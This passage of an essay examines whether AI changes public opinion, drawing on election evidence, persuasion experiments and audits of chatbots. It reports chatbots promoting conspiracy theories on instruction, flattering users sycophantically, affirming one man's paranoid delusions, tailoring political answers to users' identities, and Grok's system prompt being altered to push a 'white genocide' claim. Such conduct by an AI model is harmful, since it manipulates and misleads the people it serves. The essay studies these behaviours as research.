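The 2024 elections went roughly as Williams had expected. Simon and Altay conclude that the large effects many had predicted did not occur, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, likewise found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that there was no catastrophe but warn against mistaking this for stability.

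Simon and Altay argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were exaggerated, and Williams drew on their work in his essay, so their agreement with him doesn't independently confirm his reasoning. Their review adds evidence from the 2024 elections to an argument that all three already accepted.

The American midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns used far more AI. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee that the Texas Democrat James Talarico never filmed. In it, he seems to look into the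 camera and call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat.

*Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) quotes a field report by Harvard's Ash Center that, despite all this material, had found "no standout stories" as of late October of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular group of voters. This supports Williams's forecast only modestly, because the finding predates the vote and a deception that nobody noticed would not have become a story.

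More than 80% of the AI ads came from Republican campaigns or allied committees, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). We would expect this if AI mainly helps organisations that already have money and an audience. However, a count of paid ads includes only groups that can afford to advertise and leaves out anonymous accounts that post for free.

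In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues also expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it transforms them. They predict that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. They base these predictions on earlier research, not new measurements. They expect the largest effects to come from AI making production and monitoring easier for actors with few resources, and from states that control AI's development, which may build their preferred narratives into it.

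Their prediction about poorly resourced actors complicates Williams's premise that the establishment will have the stronger AI, because a small group may gain more from its first competent writing tool than a government gains from a better one. Their concern about states, however, resembles his worry about established narratives, and it is most serious in the undemocratic countries that his argument leaves out.

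Control by large companies also doesn't guarantee that their products will refuse to help with disinformation. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, with further tests in October. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in conversation. But chatbots still made fake election images, and most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. GPT-4's refusal to defend the stolen-election claim was therefore a poor guide to how well such safeguards would work for images.

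### Harms that election results can miss

Election results are a poor way to detect the effects of disinformation. If AI-generated ads persuaded one voter in 500 to switch from one party to the other, the margin between the parties would change by 0.4 percentage points. That is too little to distinguish from all the other influences on a vote, but enough to decide a very close race. Researchers would need experiments or good data on who saw the ads to find such an effect.

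Campaigns may also hide what they do. According to *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025), the Trump campaign publicly dismissed the use of data in 2016 and seemed to lag in advertising, and outsiders learned only later how heavily it had relied on digital ads. The most effective uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may also stay unknown until 2027 or later.

Other harms have little to do with who wins. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026. People had seen them tens of millions of times. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* rates 46 of them (41%) as having substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, including violent unrest, abuse, damage to health and financial loss, and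 the other 66 as having little or none. The sample was not exhaustive, so the 41% does not describe AI misinformation in general. The ratings also mostly concern potential harm and do not establish how many people the items harmed.

Williams's theory offers little reassurance about fraud, because it explains political beliefs that do the believer almost no harm if they are wrong, whereas a scam victim has a strong reason to want the truth. A fraudster also needs no lasting reputation, because he can impersonate someone the victim trusts and disappear after one payment. One commenter on the 2024 essay thought scams aimed at individuals deserved much more concern than attempts to undermine political trust.

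Deepfakes may also make people doubt genuine evidence. During the 2024 presidential campaign, people spread a viral claim that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a large crowd. The supposed evidence was that the side of her plane showed no reflection of the crowd. As the Atlantic Council (2024) explains, thousands of people had seen the crowd, journalists had taken their own photographs, and the plane was angled away from it. The rationalization constraint suggests why such claims appeal to partisans, who need some reason to reject an unwelcome photograph. Because deepfakes exist, they can say that any photograph is fake.

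Researchers call the benefit to dishonest politicians the "liar's dividend". Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to it. They argue that politicians have always found ways to deny embarrassing facts, and that a denial works mainly on people who already trust the person making it. They also describe a small German experiment in which people who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning it was fake. The participants saw only one short video and the researchers did not retest them, so the loss of trust may have been brief.

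In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) describe a report by Los Angeles County's registrar that someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in support of fraud claims during California's June 2026 primary. They write that election officials now worry less about a fake ad for a candidate than about fake evidence for whatever conspiracy theory is popular on election night. The natural audience for such footage is people who already suspect fraud. It can give them a reason to reject the count without changing how any of them voted.

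## Chatbots as sources of correction and of rationalization

Popular chatbots, unlike propagandists, already have an audience. In his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026), Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts towards popular opinion, and that LLMs are shifting some of it back to experts. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling LLMs "a technocratising force".

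Williams argues that social media helped populists mainly by giving a platform to views, some xenophobic or conspiratorial, that editors and broadcasters had kept out, and by making it easier to organise around them. Likes and reposts also made pundits depend more on their audiences' reactions. In the terms of his 2022 article, producers of rationalizations could immediately see what their customers wanted.

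The journalist Dylan Matthews had already made a similar case for LLMs in *Pro-social media*. One of his examples was Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, contradicting Musk about a fatal shooting by an immigration agent. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) describes a study of 1.6 million requests on X for Grok or its rival Perplexity to check a fact. The two chatbots usually agreed and rarely disagreed strongly. When researchers queried Grok outside X, it agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

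### Why chatbots might favour experts

Williams expects AI companies to favour expert opinion because they compete to build the most accurate system, the news site Hvylya reports. In his theory, competition between news outlets produces slant because of what their customers want, but some customers of AI companies want accuracy. A law firm won't pay for a pleasing but inaccurate summary of case law, as Vox points out. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of slanted news, such a customer has a φ of zero, because she gains nothing from hearing what she already believes. If the same LLM also answers questions about immigration, people who would have preferred comforting answers may also get the accuracy that the law firm pays for. This works only if companies can't easily give accurate answers to lawyers and comforting ones to everyone else. According to Vox, they could do so in principle but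 would find it hard in practice.

Williams also thinks chatbots explain things better than human experts. They can answer a person's particular doubts about vaccines, for example, and take any number of follow-up questions without becoming irritated. They are polite, whereas experts can be condescending. Vox adds that most of these conversations are private, so a person can concede a point without losing face.

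Williams claims only an effect "at the margin". Most people pay little attention to politics, and he thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in the media. Hvylya also reports that he calls the thesis "highly speculative" and bases it largely on his own use of LLMs. He accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that it could be dangerous for everyone to rely on the same opinions.

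The journalist John Burn-Murdoch makes a similar claim, that LLMs favour both expert consensus and moderate views. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) objects that the two can conflict. On climate change, traditional media undermined the expert consensus by giving time to lobbyists and sceptics for the sake of balance. A chatbot that always presented two sides could do the same.

### Arguments that change minds

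In experiments, chatbots change people's opinions quite easily. But if people hold some beliefs for social and emotional reasons, a chatbot's factual arguments should have little effect on those beliefs.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 LLMs, and rated the statement again. The researchers had instructed the LLM to argue for a fixed position on the issue. Compared with a control group that had no conversation, participants moved about 9 points towards the LLM's position on average, and those who had initially disagreed moved about 15. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect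 of its conversations remained.

The researchers also compared eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Instructing chatbots to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

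Chatbots that gave more facts also made more mistakes. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably did not persuade people, since another LLM was no more persuasive when told to make up facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and reported that AI was more persuasive than the experts. In the Hear This Idea interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams had predicted that AI persuasion would soon reach a ceiling, arguing that no special trick can replace good evidence and arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support his view that evidence matters, but people in conversation can't easily tell whether the evidence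 is good.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments testing whether true claims have an advantage. In these experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned a chatbot that would argue either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used four newer LLMs with their normal safeguards, which were told they could invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale for all but one of these models.

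| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

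True claims therefore had little advantage over false ones unless the model's instructions or training favored them. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it, and found the chatbot more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief in the conspiracy to below its starting level, but people outside an experiment might never have one.

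GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracies a little even when it was instructed to be accurate. It did so by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as slanted newspapers do. Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers can't flag claims that are individually true.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After chatbots argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. Chatbots arguing for the theory had much less effect on what people would post, even when they changed people's beliefs. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about claims that could damage their reputation. This fits Williams's conjecture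 that people want beliefs they can defend to others, although participants only said what they would share and did not post anything.

### Conversations people did not choose

In both sets of experiments, researchers assigned participants a chatbot to talk to. Random assignment let the researchers measure the effects of a conversation, but not who would seek it out. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up long, demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey. Their participants could have stopped after two turns without losing their fee but continued for seven on average, so the conversations apparently held their interest. However, these participants had signed up for a paid study and had no partisan alternative to switch to.

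An assigned source can change beliefs even if people would never choose it. Broockman and Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, and the viewers changed some of their opinions but mostly returned to Fox afterward. A partisan who loses an argument with a chatbot can likewise go back to a familiar commentator, or start a new conversation and ask a more leading question.

Costello and colleagues deliberately chose theories that participants were unsure about, so few of them had much to lose by changing their minds. An earlier experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), is more relevant to beliefs that people are attached to. Its participants believed conspiracy theories, including the theory that the 2020 election was stolen, and Vox reports that they lastingly revised their beliefs after debating with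 a chatbot. Williams told Hear This Idea that the effects "aren't massive, but they seem real".

This result has at least two explanations. A chatbot that rebuts each of a believer's reasons may leave her with none, and under the rationalization constraint she then can't keep the belief. Or she may never have been attached to the belief and may not have heard the case against it before. The second explanation is less favourable to Williams's theory because it doesn't require her to have a motive for believing.

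A chatbot also can't shield people from all the social consequences of changing their minds. A polite chatbot might spare Williams's imaginary voter the embarrassment of being corrected about the economy, but her friends would still expect her to agree with them. If Williams is right about social motives, chatbots should have less effect on beliefs that mark group membership. To test this, researchers would need to compare chatbots' effects on beliefs that are equally well supported but differ in how much the believer's friends care about them.

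### A market of one

According to the 2022 article, someone who wants to believe that she has no drug problem must usually find her own excuses. A chatbot can write one for her, using details of her job and her week, and revise it when she finds a flaw. This too is an inference from the article, but if it is correct, rationalizations can now be produced for one person instead of a large group of customers.

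Mullainathan and Shleifer's model gives a rough idea of what tailoring would do to political news. In the earlier example of a flat economy, two competing newspapers reported −0.75 and 0.75 to readers whose beliefs ranged evenly from −1 to 1. A chatbot that knew each user's belief could give her the slant she liked best, which in that example is halfway between the facts and her belief. A user who believed 1 would hear 0.5, and a user who believed 0.2 would hear 0.1. The average distortion would be 0.25, a third of what the two newspapers produced. Tailored news could therefore be less slanted than partisan news, but its slant would be harder for others to notice and criticise. The model also holds beliefs fixed, whereas a user whose belief became more extreme would want a larger slant.

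There is some evidence that sycophantic chatbots, which tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, have this effect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people rate sycophantic AI, cites a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues whose title states the finding: *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

People also seem to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical conversations and one with live ones, in which participants said they were 13% more likely to use a sycophantic model again for similar questions. Companies that want returning customers therefore have a reason to allow some sycophancy. But a stated intention is weaker evidence than a choice between products, and people may want flattery about a quarrel but accuracy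 about their taxes.

Figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggest that sycophancy varies by subject. As Willison quotes them, an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On both subjects, a chatbot usually can't check what the user tells it, and an agreeable answer is hard to prove wrong. Williams's original market also served these private matters poorly.

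The interviewer for Hear This Idea asked Williams whether AI might supply rationalizations for ever narrower sets of beliefs and so divide people further. Williams was not very worried. He said that people want rationalizations partly to persuade and recruit others, so they have little reason to withdraw into a private world. He also pointed out that people judge arguments by what they already believe, so they often choose ones that fail to convince outsiders. A chatbot could help them avoid this by playing the opponent, and Williams asks LLMs to criticise his own arguments.

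His answer works better for political beliefs than for private excuses. A partisan who wants to win arguments has some reason to prefer an honest critic to a flatterer, but a person who wants to avoid treatment for addiction may need to convince only herself. She may also stop wanting to talk things over with other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, based on studies that compared an AI that affirmed users' views with a neutral one.

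In extreme cases, chatbots have reinforced delusions. Vox describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, who told ChatGPT about his paranoid beliefs over several months. ChatGPT eventually began affirming them and allegedly nudged him towards killing his mother. Vox says such cases are rare. They show that a chatbot can support a belief that nobody else shares. But they are poor evidence about ordinary motivated reasoning, because a man who fears that his mother is poisoning him may not want it to be true.

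### Different answers for different partisans

Williams's argument that LLMs bring people closer to expert opinion assumes that LLMs give everyone roughly the same answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with scripted users who differed only in the political identity they revealed before asking a question. The topics included abortion, climate change and, as a trivial comparison, pineapple on pizza. GPT consistently adapted its answers to the user's identity, while Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused most users. It engaged more with conservatives but did not adapt its position to theirs. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

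Users don't have to ask for this tailoring. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to fit the politics it inferred, and in one case its recommendations included going to church. A similar concern led researchers at MIT to study long conversations, in which a chatbot has more time to learn a user's values and begin to mirror them.

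These audits measure what chatbots supply. They don't show that users want political agreement or would leave a chatbot that disagreed with them. Disagreement from an apparent ally may be useful. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers assigned participants a chatbot from their own political side or the other one, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Defying partisan expectations reduced polarization. Participants were less likely to recognise the chatbot's stance when it disagreed with them, possibly because of its respectful tone. Politeness may therefore make a correction easier to accept partly because some people don't notice the disagreement.

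### Who controls the chatbot

Several critics of the optimistic view worry more about AI companies than about their users. Brady and Finkel (2026), both professors at Northwestern University, recall that social media companies continued to optimise for engagement after seeing evidence that it spread misinformation. Vox suggests that an AI company losing the competition for business customers could make the same choice and sell consumers a chatbot that flatters them. The law firm's demand for accuracy would then do little for people using a different company's chatbot.

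An owner can also change a chatbot's politics directly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how someone altered Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to make it take claims of a "white genocide" seriously. Users noticed because the change was crude. The blogger AJ (2025) quotes a warning from Charlie Warzel and Matteo Wong that any chatbot "could be subtly tweaked" to favour one viewpoint.

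Vox replies that political bias tends to make a model less commercially useful, as Musk's experience with Grok suggests. But Costello and colleagues turned ordinary commercial versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok into effective advocates of false theories with only a written instruction. A company could give its model such an instruction for political questions without changing how it does legal work.

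Williams worries that established institutions will use AI to drown out dissent. The same worry applies to his hopes for LLMs, because a technology that shifts influence towards experts also gives its owners more say over who counts as an expert.
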